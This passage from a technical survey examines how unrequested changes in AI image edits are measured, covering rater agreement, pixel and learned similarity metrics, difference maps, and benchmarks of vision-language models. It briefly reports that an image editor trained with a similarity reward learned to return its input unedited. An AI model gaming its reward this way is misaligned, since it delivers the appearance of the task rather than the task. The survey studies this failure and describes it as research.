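| EditReward (Wu and colleagues) | 1 in the training data, 3 in the benchmark | Unprompted changes, as part of instruction following | 1 to 4 | Alpha of 0.668 for instruction following and 0.597 for visual quality |
| EditInspector (Yosef and colleagues) | 3 | Unintended distortions or anomalies | None, mild or significant | Fleiss kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 |
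| V-CAPE (Melekhov and colleagues) | 3 | Whether the product has kept its visual properties | Accept or reject | Fleiss kappa of 0.77 |
| TECCI (Agrawal and colleagues) | 5 | Unrequested changes outside the target of the edit | 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Completely") | Mean alpha of 0.58 over all three criteria |

### What agreement measures

Kappa compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

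κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea, but on an ordered scale it can treat scores of 3 and 4 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 4. The two measures can differ widely on the same ratings. In *EditReward*, the ratings with alphas of 0.668 and 0.597 had Fleiss kappas of only 0.40 and 0.31.

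Percentages of agreement can overstate consistency even more. Yosef and colleagues report average agreement of 80% to 86%. On a yes-or-no question about whether the edited object fitted the scene, all three workers gave the same answer for 57% of edits. The reported average of 86% for this question matches the share of workers who sided with the majority. With three workers and two possible answers, that share is always at least 67%, and it would average 75% if all three tossed coins. Kappa for the same question was at most 0.20.

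The kappa of 0.77 in *V-CAPE* is much higher. The annotators had completed five rounds of training to align their judgements, and they only had to accept or reject. Some errors were also easy to see, because the researchers had deliberately paired some source images with the wrong product or even the wrong category of product. Training to align judgements teaches annotators to apply the same standard, but it may also lead them to check the same places and overlook the same changes elsewhere.

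No measure of agreement between raters can reveal the changes that all of them miss. Suppose that 100 edits each contain an unrequested change, glaring in 50 and subtle in the other 50. All three raters report every glaring change and miss every subtle one. They agree on every edit, so kappa is 1, although they have missed half of the changes.

Now suppose that one of the three looks more carefully and finds 30 of the subtle changes. The average agreement between two raters falls to 80%. Chance agreement is 52%, because 60% of all answers are now "yes", so kappa drops to 0.58. The raters as a group have found more changes, but they agree much less. A majority vote also discards all 30 new finds, because the other two raters outvote the careful one.

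Majority votes are a poor way to catch changes that most people miss. If each of three raters independently has a 40% chance of noticing a change, at least two of them will notice it 35% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. Accepting a report from any one rater would catch the change 78% of the time but raise more false alarms. If each rater raises a false alarm on 10% of unchanged pairs, this rule would raise one on 27% of them, compared with 3% for a majority vote. Real raters are not independent, since some changes are hard for nearly everyone to notice, so adding raters helps less than it does in this calculation.

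Filtering out unusual raters can have a similar effect. Agrawal and colleagues removed raters whose scores had a correlation below 0.1, which excluded 10% to 17% of the ratings. This is a sensible way to remove people who click at random, but it could also remove a rater who keeps seeing changes that the others miss. That rater would probably still agree with the others about obvious changes.

Low agreement between raters is just as hard to interpret. If one rater gives a portrait with smoothed skin a 5 for consistency and another gives it a 3, the first may have missed the smoothing or may not have minded it.

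### Measuring what raters miss

To measure how many changes raters miss, researchers need to know which changes are there. They could restore the source pixels outside the edit mask in every edited image, then plant a change there in half of the images, such as a slight shift in the colour of a wall. Raters would compare each image with its source in the usual side-by-side layout and mark and describe any unrequested change. Changes marked outside the mask in the other half would give the false alarm rate needed to calculate d′.

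Afterwards, the same raters could see each pair again with the two images alternating in one place without a blank, which should make the planted change stand out. If raters find the change only now, it was visible all along and they probably missed it before. If they still cannot find it, it may be too faint to count as change blindness. A map that highlights the differing pixels could also reveal the change. Raters could then say whether they had already noticed each change and whether it bothers them, which would separate changes they missed from those they noticed but did not report or did not mind.

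No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with AI edits, but several have used parts of the method. The closest study of what people overlook is Deng's *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026). Each of its 59 participants viewed 60 scenes without a source image for comparison. Some scenes were unmodified. In the rest, AI had replaced one object and left the pixels outside the edited area unchanged. In one scene, a cat or a toaster replaced a dog. Participants said whether AI had modified each image, while their webcams tracked where they looked.

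Participants answered correctly in 841 of 1,704 trials with an edited image, or 49%. They looked at the edited area in 1,381 trials, so in at least 540 they looked at it and still thought the image was unmodified. Webcam eye tracking is imprecise, so in some of these trials they may have looked just beside the edit. People recognised implausible replacements, such as a toaster, significantly more often than plausible ones, but plausibility had no significant effect on how much they looked at the edit. Most unrequested changes, such as smoothed skin or a repainted wall, are plausible.

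Other researchers planted items to check their raters or their images. In *Look here! A parametric learning based approach to redirect visual attention* (2020), crowd workers saw an original next to an edited version and rated how edited the second one looked. The researchers included check images and discarded the data of anyone who rated one of these as not edited. Together with checks on screen size and viewing time, this removed about 15% of the data. Such checks identify inattentive raters but don't measure what attentive raters miss.

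*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) describes a test for VLMs that contains 452 photographs of objects with an essential part removed. Three annotators judged these and the 452 originals in shuffled order, without knowing which were edited. In 97.6% of their answers about the edited images, they correctly said that the part was not visible. This figure is weak evidence of how often people miss unrequested changes, because the question directed the annotators to the missing part and the researchers re-edited any image that at least two annotators had got wrong.

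*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) comes closest to separating what people see from what they report. The researchers added cues to edited images to test whether these would bias VLM judges, and asked human annotators to check that the cues left the edit itself intact. The annotators saw five kinds of cue mixed with sham controls and answered "No", "Slightly" or "Yes" to whether each had changed the edit. Under a rule set in advance, only "Yes" counted as a change. By that rule, one cue, an inset, changed the edit in 2 of 30 cases, compared with none of the 30 controls, which was not a significant difference. Counting "Slightly" as well raised the number to 11 of 30, still with none among the controls, and made the difference significant. The annotators had therefore noticed some effect in nine cases that the original rule recorded as no change, though they knew the hypothesis, which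 may have influenced their answers.

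## Similarity metrics and where they part from human judgement

Similarity metrics don't depend on memory or attention, so they are a natural check on raters, but most of their designers aimed to match human perception. As *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) explains, researchers judge these metrics by how well their scores correlate with human perception.

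A metric can be used to predict what people will notice or to detect what has changed, but these purposes conflict. A metric that matched raters' answers perfectly would miss any change that all of them overlooked, so one that detected every change would often differ from their answers even when it worked as intended.

### Pixel error

The simplest metrics compare two images pixel by pixel. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference over all N pixel values. PSNR converts this error to decibels:

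MSE = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the values of the same pixel in the two images, from 0 to 255. These formulas are not fitted to human judgements, and their results don't depend on where the differences are or what they depict.

If every pixel in a 20 by 20 patch of a 1,000 by 1,000 grey image changes by 100 levels, the squared differences add up to 400 × 10,000, or 4 million. Dividing by the million pixels in the image gives an MSE of 4 and a PSNR of about 42.1 decibels. Changing every pixel in the image by 2 levels gives the same MSE and PSNR, because each squared difference is 4. The 2-level change would be hard to see, but the patch could hold one digit of a house number, and changing it might turn a 3 into an 8.

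The mean absolute difference, another common pixel measure, averages the sizes of the differences without squaring them. It is 0.04 levels for the patch with the altered digit and 2 levels for the overall shift. By this measure, the nearly invisible shift is 50 times as large as the change to the digit.

Pixel error also stays low for some changes that affect a picture's look. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blurring causes a large perceptual change but a small pixel error. Suppose, for example, an edit smooths the skin of a face that fills a tenth of the picture, where pores and fine lines make the skin 3 levels lighter or darker than its average. Removing this texture completely gives an MSE of 0.9 and a PSNR of 48.6 decibels, a better score than the altered digit gets.

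PSNR can also drop sharply when a picture moves slightly but looks the same. Suppose a fabric has stripes one pixel wide that alternate between levels 100 and 150. If an editor moves the picture sideways by one pixel, every light stripe lands where a dark one was. Each pixel changes by 50 levels and the PSNR drops to 14.2 decibels, though the fabric looks the same. Moving a plain wall by one pixel would produce no error. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) write in *Image Quality Assessment* that people may not perceive mild shifts and stretches at all.

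### Local structure

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images instead of single pixels. For each window, it uses the mean brightness μ, the variance σ², and the covariance σxy, which measures whether the two images get lighter and darker in the same places:

SSIM = [(2μxμy + C₁) × (2σxy + C₂)] / [(μx² + μy² + C₁) × (σx² + σy² + C₂)]

The small constants C₁ and C₂ keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical windows score 1, and the usual overall score is the average over all windows. *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions to Two-Alternative Forced Choice* (2024) describes SSIM as one of the hand-designed measures that drew on findings in vision science. Its formula is based on an idea about how people perceive structure and was not fitted to a collection of human judgements.

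SSIM rates the altered digit as a bigger change to the grey image than the overall shift, as a person probably would, but both scores are nearly perfect. If the grey level is 128, the patch becomes lighter and the windows are 11 by 11 pixels, the average is about 0.9992 for the digit and 0.9999 for the shift. Most windows along the edge of the patch score below 0.1, but they barely lower the average because almost a million other windows are unaffected. The digit would be immediately visible in the individual window scores.

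SSIM depends on alignment even more than PSNR does. In the striped fabric, light stripes in one image coincide with dark stripes in the other, so the covariance is negative and SSIM falls to about −0.9. SSIM also tends to penalise blur only lightly. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a neural-network distance and found that the pairs only SSIM scored as close generally contained some blur.

### Distances between network features

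Newer metrics pass both images through a neural network and compare the activations inside it, known as features. Early layers mainly capture brightness and colour, and later ones capture shape.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, starts from a network that already classifies photographs. At each position p in layer l, the network produces a list of activations. The metric scales each list to unit length, subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies every entry by a weight, and adds up the squares. It averages the results over all positions and then sums over the layers:

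LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ meanₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (x̂ₗₚ − ŷₗₚ)‖²

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The researchers fitted the weights wₗ (1,472 for one of the networks) to people's choices between distorted patches of 64 by 64 pixels. They kept the patches small so that people would judge low-level appearance rather than the meaning of a scene. Like SSIM, LPIPS compares matching positions, so a shift can inflate the distance. Both also average over the picture, so a small local change can have little effect on the result.

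Ding and colleagues designed DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity) to tolerate differences that people hardly see in textures such as grass or pebbles. It uses a modified classification network, with the original pixels as an extra layer. For each feature map, which is the grid of values that one kind of feature takes across the picture, DISTS computes two terms:

texture = (2μxμy + c₁) / (μx² + μy² + c₁)

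structure = (2σxy + c₂) / (σx² + σy² + c₂)

The DISTS distance is 1 minus a weighted sum of all these terms. The researchers fitted the weights to human ratings of image quality while also minimising the distance between crops of the same texture. One of their examples compares a photograph of grass with a compressed copy of itself and with a fresh sample of the same grass. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS rate the compressed copy as closer to the original, whereas human raters and DISTS rate the fresh sample as closer.

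DISTS computes its means and covariances over the whole image, so its score carries little information about individual places. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment*, consider this a flaw because real photographs have texture in some places and distinct structure in others. Their revised version estimates how likely each patch is to be texture and weights the texture and structure terms accordingly.

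DreamSim compares whole images using embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a complete picture:

DreamSim(x, y) = 1 − cos(E(x), E(y))

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) explains that DreamSim combines embeddings from several models, and that its developers tuned them on about 20,000 triplets of synthetic images in which people had judged which of two images was more like a third. The developers wanted to capture differences in layout, pose and content that LPIPS and PSNR tend to miss. Nothing in this training requires the distance to grow when a change leaves the overall resemblance intact.

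CLIP and DINO similarity both measure the cosine similarity between image embeddings, but neither model was trained on human judgements of similarity. CLIP learned to match images with text, so its training does little to make it encode details that captions seldom mention, such as the exact shade of a wall. DINO learned from images without labels.

*ProductConsistency* (Khanna, Yadav and Singh, 2026) computes both similarities on the product alone, using detection and segmentation networks to crop it out of the source and edited images. When Qwen-Image-Edit was fine-tuned on pictures of products, the paper's measure of lettering errors fell from 1.07 to 0.78, but DINO similarity also fell slightly, from 0.708 to 0.695. Other details of the products may have got worse at the same time, but a reader with only the DINO scores would not know that the lettering had become more accurate.

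### What the human comparisons measured

The evidence behind LPIPS comes from 484,000 judgements that Zhang and colleagues collected online. Most were forced choices, in which a person saw an image patch and two distorted versions of it and chose the version closer to the original. Each choice took about three seconds. The distortions included noise, blur, colour shifts, compression and the output of neural networks.

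Pixel error matched a person's choice of patch 63.2% of the time and SSIM 63.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Features from three classification networks reached 67.0% to 68.9% before any fitting to the judgements. Two people agreed with each other 73.9% of the time. A metric can score higher than this because it can match the majority's choice. If four out of five people choose the same patch, two people picked at random agree 68% of the time, but a metric that chooses that patch agrees with 80% of people.

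Fitting the weights raised agreement with human judgements by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on patches from real image-processing software. Retraining the entire network on the judgements lowered agreement on those patches. The judgements, though numerous, were apparently too narrow to teach a network about similarity in general.

A forced choice shows which of two differences people considered smaller, but not whether they noticed either one. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which showed people a patch and a distorted version for one second each, with a 250-millisecond gap between them, and asked whether the two were the same. This sequence is close to a single cycle of the flicker experiment.

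People called 27.9% of the distorted pairs the same, even though the patches were tiny and there was no requested change to distract them. Some of the distortions may have been too faint for anyone to see. People also called 70.4% of the control pairs the same. Four fifths of these controls were identical and the rest were heavily distorted, so if nobody called a heavily distorted pair the same, the false alarm rate on identical pairs was 12% and d′ was about 1.8. Metrics that did well on the forced choices also tended to do well on this test, with a correlation of 0.93.

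Later tests show how much a metric's success depends on the question people are asked. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) tested LPIPS and DreamSim on Zhang's patches, on NIGHTS, the dataset of triplets behind DreamSim, and on a new collection. NIGHTS contains 20,019 triplets, according to *DiffSim* (2024). For the new collection, people saw three generated images and chose the one that differed most, first overall and then in particular aspects such as lighting or pose.

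| Test | Guessing | LPIPS | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's patches | 50% | 68.4% | 68.3% |
| NIGHTS | 50% | 76.4% | 96.2% |
| New collection, overall difference | 33.3% | 53.9% | 65.1% |
| New collection, average over all aspects | 33.3% | 46.2% | 50.5% |

DreamSim performs best on the dataset its developers used to tune it. It does no better than LPIPS on small patches. Averaged over all aspects, both metrics fall well short of the 67.5% rate at which two people agree. A metric with a single output produces the same result whether the aspect being compared is the colour of a sofa or the camera angle.

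Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM on the new judgements to make their own metric, which also takes a phrase naming the aspect to compare. It comes within 2.8 points of human agreement but doesn't isolate the aspect completely. When the aspect was the number of objects, it scored a picture of two ducks as closer to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of anything else.

We can learn little from these results about small unrequested changes, because the collection largely leaves them out. The researchers instructed a language model to write prompts for images that people could tell apart at a glance. They also dropped an aspect from the test if at least three of five people answered "can't tell". A VLM had proposed the aspects, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this could systematically exclude those that VLMs fail to capture. They built another test from 256 pairs of edits by seven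 editors, asking about both the aspect the instruction targeted and those that should have stayed the same. They applied the same "can't tell" rule to this test.

*Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) also compared metrics, using textures. The researchers paired 10,000 crops of original textures with each other and 10,000 with generated imitations. A good metric should give a smaller distance to two crops of the same original than to a crop and an imitation. DreamSim did this more consistently than LPIPS or DISTS, although Ding and colleagues had fitted DISTS to tolerate variation within a texture. The researchers assumed, without asking anyone, that people would find two originals more alike.

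All these tests measure how well a metric predicts human judgements, so some of the disagreement may come from changes that people missed, as in Le Moan and Pedersen's study of memory and ratings. Testing metrics on images with deliberately added changes of known size would show whether they detect changes reliably, without relying on human ratings.

Suppose an editor redraws every brick in a wall but keeps the same style of brickwork. A small DISTS distance would correctly predict that people are unlikely to notice the change, but it would not show that every brick had been redrawn. PSNR would register the change, but it would also give a poor score to the original image shifted by one pixel.

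### Metrics that take the instruction into account

A metric that compares only the source and the result cannot distinguish a requested change from an unrequested one. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Preserve or Modify?*, call this context blindness. Metrics that compare only the result with a text have the reverse problem, since a completely new picture can match the text. Directional CLIP similarity tries to cover both by comparing the change in the image with the change in its description:

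CLIP_dir = cos(E(edited image) − E(source image), E(target text) − E(source text))

Kim and colleagues asked 105 people to choose the better edit in each pair, considering both how well it preserved the source and how well it matched the text. They then measured how often each metric favoured the same edit, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a set of general edits, LPIPS scored 0.360 and DINO similarity 0.348, both worse than chance. CLIP similarity to the source scored 0.730 and directional CLIP 0.697. For face edits, LPIPS scored 0.465 and CLIP similarity 0.848.

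A score below one half can arise because an edit that carries out more of the request usually differs more from the source, and LPIPS penalizes that difference. This makes LPIPS a poor measure of overall preference, but it doesn't show that LPIPS fails to measure preservation. The study is small, with 35 to 39 questions for each of three datasets, and the image editors it tested predate the current generation.

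LPIPS ranked three face editors in the same order as people did, but it agreed with people on fewer than half of the individual choices. A metric may therefore be good enough to compare editors by their averages over many pictures but useless for deciding whether a particular edit is acceptable.

In a second test, Kim and colleagues compared three versions of each edit: a good edit from an existing dataset, a new picture generated from the target text without the source, and the source with only a negligible transformation. A metric passed if it scored the good edit highest. On 1,053 local edits from the MagicBrush dataset, LPIPS never passed and pixel error passed in 0.2% of cases. This is expected, because a near-copy should be closest to the source.

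By the same reasoning, CLIP similarity to the source should have failed too, but it passed in 81% of cases. In those cases, a requested, visible edit must have moved the image's embedding less far from the source than the near-copy's transformation did, even though the researchers considered that transformation negligible. Passing this test is a bad sign for a measure of preservation, since it suggests that a local change of similar size could barely affect the score.

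Kim and colleagues report that directional CLIP favoured the new picture over the good edit in 35.1% of the MagicBrush cases and in 63% of 100 cases from another benchmark, TEdBench. Simply mixing a preservation metric with a text metric didn't help either, and many mixtures agreed with people less well than the better of the two metrics did alone.

The researchers' own metric, AugCLIP, estimates what an ideal edit would look like in CLIP's terms. A VLM lists attributes of the source image and of the target text, and CLIP turns each attribute into an embedding. The method then finds a boundary, w·z + b = 0, that separates source attributes from target attributes. Starting from the source image, it computes the smallest step v that reaches the target side, and compares the edited image with that point:

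v = −[(w·E(source) + b) / ‖w‖²] × w

AugCLIP = cos(E(edited image), E(source) + v)

AugCLIP sets its target point by taking the smallest step that would make the edit, which favors minimal change. It matched human judgement better than directional CLIP did, scoring 0.831 on general edits and 0.883 on faces, and it passed the three-version test in 88.9% of MagicBrush cases. However, it still relies on CLIP's embeddings, so if smoothing the skin or tinting the wall hardly moves the embedding, a better target point won't reveal the change.

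### Attacks on learned metrics

Anyone who can compute a learned metric's gradient can look for changes that move the score without being visible. The gradient gives, for each pixel value, how much the distance would rise if that value rose slightly. An attacker raises the values with a positive gradient and lowers those with a negative one, all by a tiny amount ε. To a first approximation, the distance then changes by

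ε × Σ |gᵢ|

where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i. The effect of a single pixel is minute, but the effects add up. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has 3 million values. If a change of one level in each moves the distance by one ten-millionth, changing all of them in the right directions moves it by 0.3. No viewer would notice a difference of one level.

One defence against deliberate perturbations is to design the metric so that its score cannot change much when the image changes little. *LipSim* (2023) presents a metric with provable robustness of this kind, which Wang and colleagues cite as an improvement. This usefully limits false alarms, but it doesn't ensure that the score changes enough when an editor makes a small change that matters, since even a metric that always returned zero would be perfectly robust.

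When a metric is used to train an editor, the more worrying failure is a low distance between images that look different. To test for this, Ding and colleagues started from white noise or a heavily compressed copy of a reference photograph and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to reduce the metric's distance to the photograph. If the metric accounts for every visible difference, this should recover the photograph.

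In every run the distance fell far below its starting value, but the resulting pictures differed greatly. Two of the metrics, GMSD and GTI-CNN, failed badly when the search started from noise. The search with LPIPS produced a picture with most of the structure in place but some visible artefacts. With DISTS, the search recovered the photograph from both starting points. Ding and colleagues attribute this to including the original pixels as a layer, which ensures that different images never have identical features.

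A successful attack on a similarity metric is weak evidence of how the metric scores ordinary edits, because ordinary editors do not search for its weaknesses. Reinforcement learning can lead an editor to exploit them unintentionally when the metric is used as a reward. Khanna and colleagues trained an editor with an embedding similarity as a reward, and it learned to reproduce its input instead of editing it.

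### Masked measures and difference maps

The most direct way to measure preservation is to leave out the region that the edit should affect. Chen and colleagues use the mean absolute difference outside an edit mask M, which is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere:

off-target difference = Σ (1 − M) × |edited − source| / Σ (1 − M)

Chen and colleagues applied the measure to 600 edits, using the segmentation network SAM 2 to draw masks around the target objects. The unmodified FLUX.1 Kontext scored 0.204. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the formula averages over the colour channels, that is about 52 of 255 levels. A slight drift in tint could not produce a difference that large, so displaced or redrawn areas probably account for much of it. Chen and colleagues note that the measure depends on mask quality and alignment. In the striped fabric, a one-pixel shift alone would give an off-target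 difference of 50 levels.

A mask around an object also leaves out the changes the object should cause elsewhere in the image. Suppose a new lamp correctly lightens 30% of the area outside its mask by 10 levels. The off-target difference is then 3 levels. An editor that leaves out the lamp's light gets a difference of 0, the best possible score. If it also alters a digit on a distant sign, as in the grey image, the difference is about 0.04, so the correct light adds about 75 times as much to the difference as the wrong digit.

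A wider mask, such as Jiang and colleagues' core and halo, removes part of this penalty, but the score then ignores every other change within the mask. Even a tight mask can have this problem. If a mask for glasses covers the eyes, the score ignores any change in eye colour.

The mask's position depends on the request. A removed object has to be outlined in the source image and an added one in the result, while a replacement needs both outlines. Segmentation can go wrong even when it uses the right image. He and colleagues mention a request to add a notebook to a picture that already contained some, where the segmentation network may select all the notebooks. Any damage to the old notebooks would then fall inside the mask and go uncounted.

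He and colleagues report a consistency score that combines pixel differences with DINO similarity, averaged over the objects and background that should stay the same. The score is less dependent on a single kind of error, but it leaves the border of the edit largely unexamined. When they carried source content over at an additional late stage of generation, consistency for replacements rose from 92.0 to 92.2, while a VLM's naturalness rating fell from 7.98 to 7.94. The drop is tiny, but they also describe visible artefacts where preserved pixels met newly generated ones.

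A difference map shows the absolute difference at every pixel, usually with brighter spots for larger differences, rather than reducing the comparison to one number. He and colleagues print these maps beside their results, showing at a glance that the unmodified editor had altered a fox and a woman's appearance, though the instructions concerned neither. A map of the grey image would show the altered digit as a bright square, a change that neither PSNR nor average SSIM reveals. The map needs no edit mask, but somebody has to compare it with the instruction to decide which bright areas are legitimate.

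Difference maps need aligned images, because even a slight misalignment produces differences along edges throughout the image. They also contain noise from the editor's autoencoder. For FLUX, the typical error is about 3%, or 7 brightness levels out of 255, which hides a wall that has become 2 levels darker. Averaging the signed differences over a region can reveal the change, because random errors mostly cancel while the consistent darkening remains. Over 100 by 100 pixels, an independent error of 7 levels per pixel would shrink to 0.07. Real errors are correlated between neighbouring pixels, so averaging reduces them less, but a change of 2 levels across a whole wall should still be detectable.

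## How well vision-language models find small differences

Unlike a difference map, a VLM can describe a difference in words, for example that a wall has become darker or a sign has lost a letter. However, it can't report a difference that is lost when it processes the two images.

### From two images to an answer

*Stateful Visual Encoders for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of open VLMs. A pair of images goes through four steps, counting the resizing that large images need.

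1. The software shrinks each image to a size the model accepts and cuts it into square patches.
2. A visual encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, its features. It handles one image at a time, so it encodes the edited picture without any access to the source.
3. A connector converts the features into visual tokens, which have the same format as the language model's words. It often merges several patches into one token.
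4. The language model receives the tokens of both images together with the question. Only here does any comparison take place.

Suppose a photograph is shrunk from 4,096 pixels wide to 1,024 and divided into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A mark of 12 by 12 pixels becomes 3 by 3. It falls inside a single patch about three times in four, and otherwise nearly always lies across two. Within one patch it fills 9 of 256 pixels, or 3.5%. If the connector merges four patches into a token, as in several open models, the mark covers less than 1% of the area the token represents.

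Fine detail can disappear when software shrinks the image before encoding. If the software averages blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, a line one pixel wide keeps only a quarter of its contrast. Pores two pixels wide mostly average out, so natural and smoothed skin may be almost identical by the time they reach the encoder.

The encoder can remove more detail. Developers usually train it much as they train CLIP or DINO, which does little to reward recording fine detail. Wang and colleagues argue that encoding each image separately can weaken small changes before the language model compares them, especially changes that don't alter the scene's meaning. Some connectors are also very coarse. Gemma 3 pools every image into 256 tokens, so each token covers about 256 by 256 pixels of a square photograph 4,096 pixels wide.

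### Comparing the images inside the encoder

Wang and colleagues tested an alternative in which the encoder uses the first image while it processes the second. They added a cross-attention layer to each block of the encoder. For each patch of the second image, the layer computes a query, compares it with all patches of the first image, and gives the patch a weighted mix of their features. A small additional network then processes the result. The researchers initially set the output weights of the new parts to zero, so the modified model behaved the same as the original when training began.

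In one test, the model estimated the distance between red dots placed on two different screenshots, and its average error fell from 0.0117 to 0.0056 on a normalised scale. In another, it described four changes between rendered scenes of 30 to 40 objects, and its accuracy rose from 91.1% to 92.7%.

A control model had the same extra layers, but they attended only to the image being encoded. Its error on the dots was 0.0062, and its accuracy on the scenes was 91.6%. Most of the improvement on the dots therefore came from the extra layers and their training. The improvement on the scenes was smaller, and about two thirds of it came from access to the other image.

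The gain on the scenes also varied across five VLM families, from 0.1 points for GLM-4.6V-Flash to 7.9 for Gemma 3. Early comparison may help most in models whose connector discards the most information, though these models differ in many other ways.

The researchers also used 1,400 pairs of source and edited images and asked models to work out the instruction behind each edit. Another VLM preferred the new design's answer in 209 cases and the ordinary design's in 171, with 1,020 ties. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Separate encoding probably does some harm, but these tests don't suggest that it accounts for most of what VLMs miss.

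### Ten kinds of change

*VDIFF-BENCH* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,756 questions about 1,543 pairs of images. Each question had four options: a true difference, two false ones and "There is no difference between the two images." The false differences were close to the true one. If a bird had vanished from the top of a picture, for example, a false option might name the birds next to it. The models had to answer with only a letter.

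The researchers took many pairs from existing collections and made others themselves. For the low-level changes they used portraits, partly because people had complained that editors altered their skin. They created four such changes with formulas:

- For noise, they added a random value to every pixel and colour channel, with a standard deviation of 15 levels out of 255.
- For texture, they blurred the picture, most strongly on skin, while protecting edges. They also lowered contrast and saturation slightly, which gave the skin a plastic look.
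- For whole-image colour, they shifted the colour channels by up to 12 levels.
- For some of the illumination pairs, which used other photographs, they brightened or darkened the entire picture.

| Kind of change | Highest of 11 models | Grok 4.3 | Lowest of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion or pose | 97.1% | 96.4% | 74.6% |
| Substitution or size | 97.5% | 83.9% | 46.2% |
| Colour of one region | 95.9% | 89.4% | 73.5% |
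| Text | 92.8% | 90.0% | 52.5% |
| Position | 88.6% | 75.9% | 43.7% |
| Appearance or disappearance | 79.6% | 68.7% | 32.8% |
| Colour of the whole image | 93.9% | 87.1% | 1.4% |
| Illumination | 90.8% | 55.9% | 18.5% |
| Texture | 87.6% | 15.3% | 3.4% |
| Noise or resolution | 100% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| All questions | 89.6% | 67.3% | 35.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score and LLaVA-OneVision-7B the lowest. Grok 4.3, a large commercial model, was nearly perfect on motion but almost always wrong about noise. Size alone doesn't explain these gaps. The open model Kimi K2.5 got 88.8% of the low-level questions right, while its successor Kimi K3 got 82.8%.

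A score of 5.3% is far below the 25% that random guessing would give. Grok 4.3 chose "no difference" for 79.3% of the noise questions and 72.3% of the texture questions. Noise of this strength is a large change by pixel measures, with a PSNR of about 24.6 decibels. The prompt told the models to choose the option that described "a real difference", so even weak evidence of grain should have favored the option that mentioned it. Still, the result doesn't prove that no information about the difference reached the language model. A version without the "no difference" option would show whether Grok 4.3 could tell which picture was noisier.

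Every pair contains a change, so the test cannot measure false alarms. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose "no difference" in only 0.5% of cases, which could reflect sharp perception, a bias against that answer, or both. Guessing among all four options would score 25%, while guessing among only the three that describe a change would score 33.3%.

The way the options were written also gave away some answers. A method that used only their capitalisation and punctuation, without the images, scored 61.2% on appearance and disappearance and 57.6% on position. Four of the 11 models scored lower than this on appearance and disappearance, so they evidently did not make full use of the clue, but a score of 79.6% is less impressive when the clue is there.

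Differences between the rows may also come from the pictures themselves. Many vanished objects are tiny details in drawn puzzles or low-resolution surveillance frames, whereas the smoothed faces are large portraits. The table therefore doesn't show that a vanished cup would be harder to find than smoothed skin in the same photograph.

### What changes when the task changes

*VLM-SubtleBench* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2026) contains about 13,000 questions about pairs of images from everyday photographs, games, factories, aerial surveys, medical scans and simple drawings. Models were tested on 11,700 of them, and the best, GPT-5-thinking, answered 77.8% correctly. People were tested on a random tenth of the questions and answered 95.5% correctly. Guessing would give 43.3%.

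Most of these questions named the relevant property, for example by asking in which picture an apple was peeled more. The human score therefore measures how well people compare pictures when they know what to look for, not how often they would notice the same differences unprompted. When models had to describe a difference in their own words, a language model accepted only 43.0% of GPT-5-thinking's descriptions.

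In *DiffSpot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to list all the differences between two screenshots of a web page, and also measured false alarms. They changed one property in the page's code, such as the roundness of a button's corners, and kept the pair only if no pixel changed outside the edited element. This produced 3,900 changed pairs, to which they added 500 unchanged ones. They made the changes in code because human annotators tend to record differences that are conspicuous or easy to name.

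Of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the most changes, 40.7%, and reported a difference in 1.6% of the unchanged pairs. Counting each correctly named change as a hit gives it a d′ of about 1.9. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 found about 31% of the changes but reported differences in just 0.4% of the unchanged pairs, which gives them a d′ of 2.2 and 2.1. They may have been more cautious about reporting changes rather than worse at seeing them. Kimi K2.5 came second in overall accuracy, finding 36.4% of the changes, but it reported differences in 12.8% of the unchanged pairs, which gives it a d′ of 0.8.

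These hit rates underestimate how often models notice changes, because noticing a change but naming it wrongly was not counted as a hit. The ranking of the top models is also uncertain, since 0.4% of 500 pairs is two pairs and 1.6% is eight. The two screenshots in each unchanged pair were identical, so false alarms could be more common in edited photographs, which contain a requested change and slight errors from the editor's autoencoder.

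*MinCU* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) required models to describe a change and draw a box around it in both images. The 2,000 test pairs were made with an image editor and divided equally between changes of object, attribute, count and position. An answer counted only if the description, the name of the object and the boxes were all good enough. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B had the highest score of the general-purpose models, 51.8 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 19.6, although it answered 84.4% of the questions on VDiff-Bench correctly. GPT-5.4's descriptions in MinCU were on average close to the reference texts, but its boxes overlapped poorly with the correct ones, so its low score may reflect difficulty drawing boxes more than difficulty finding changes.

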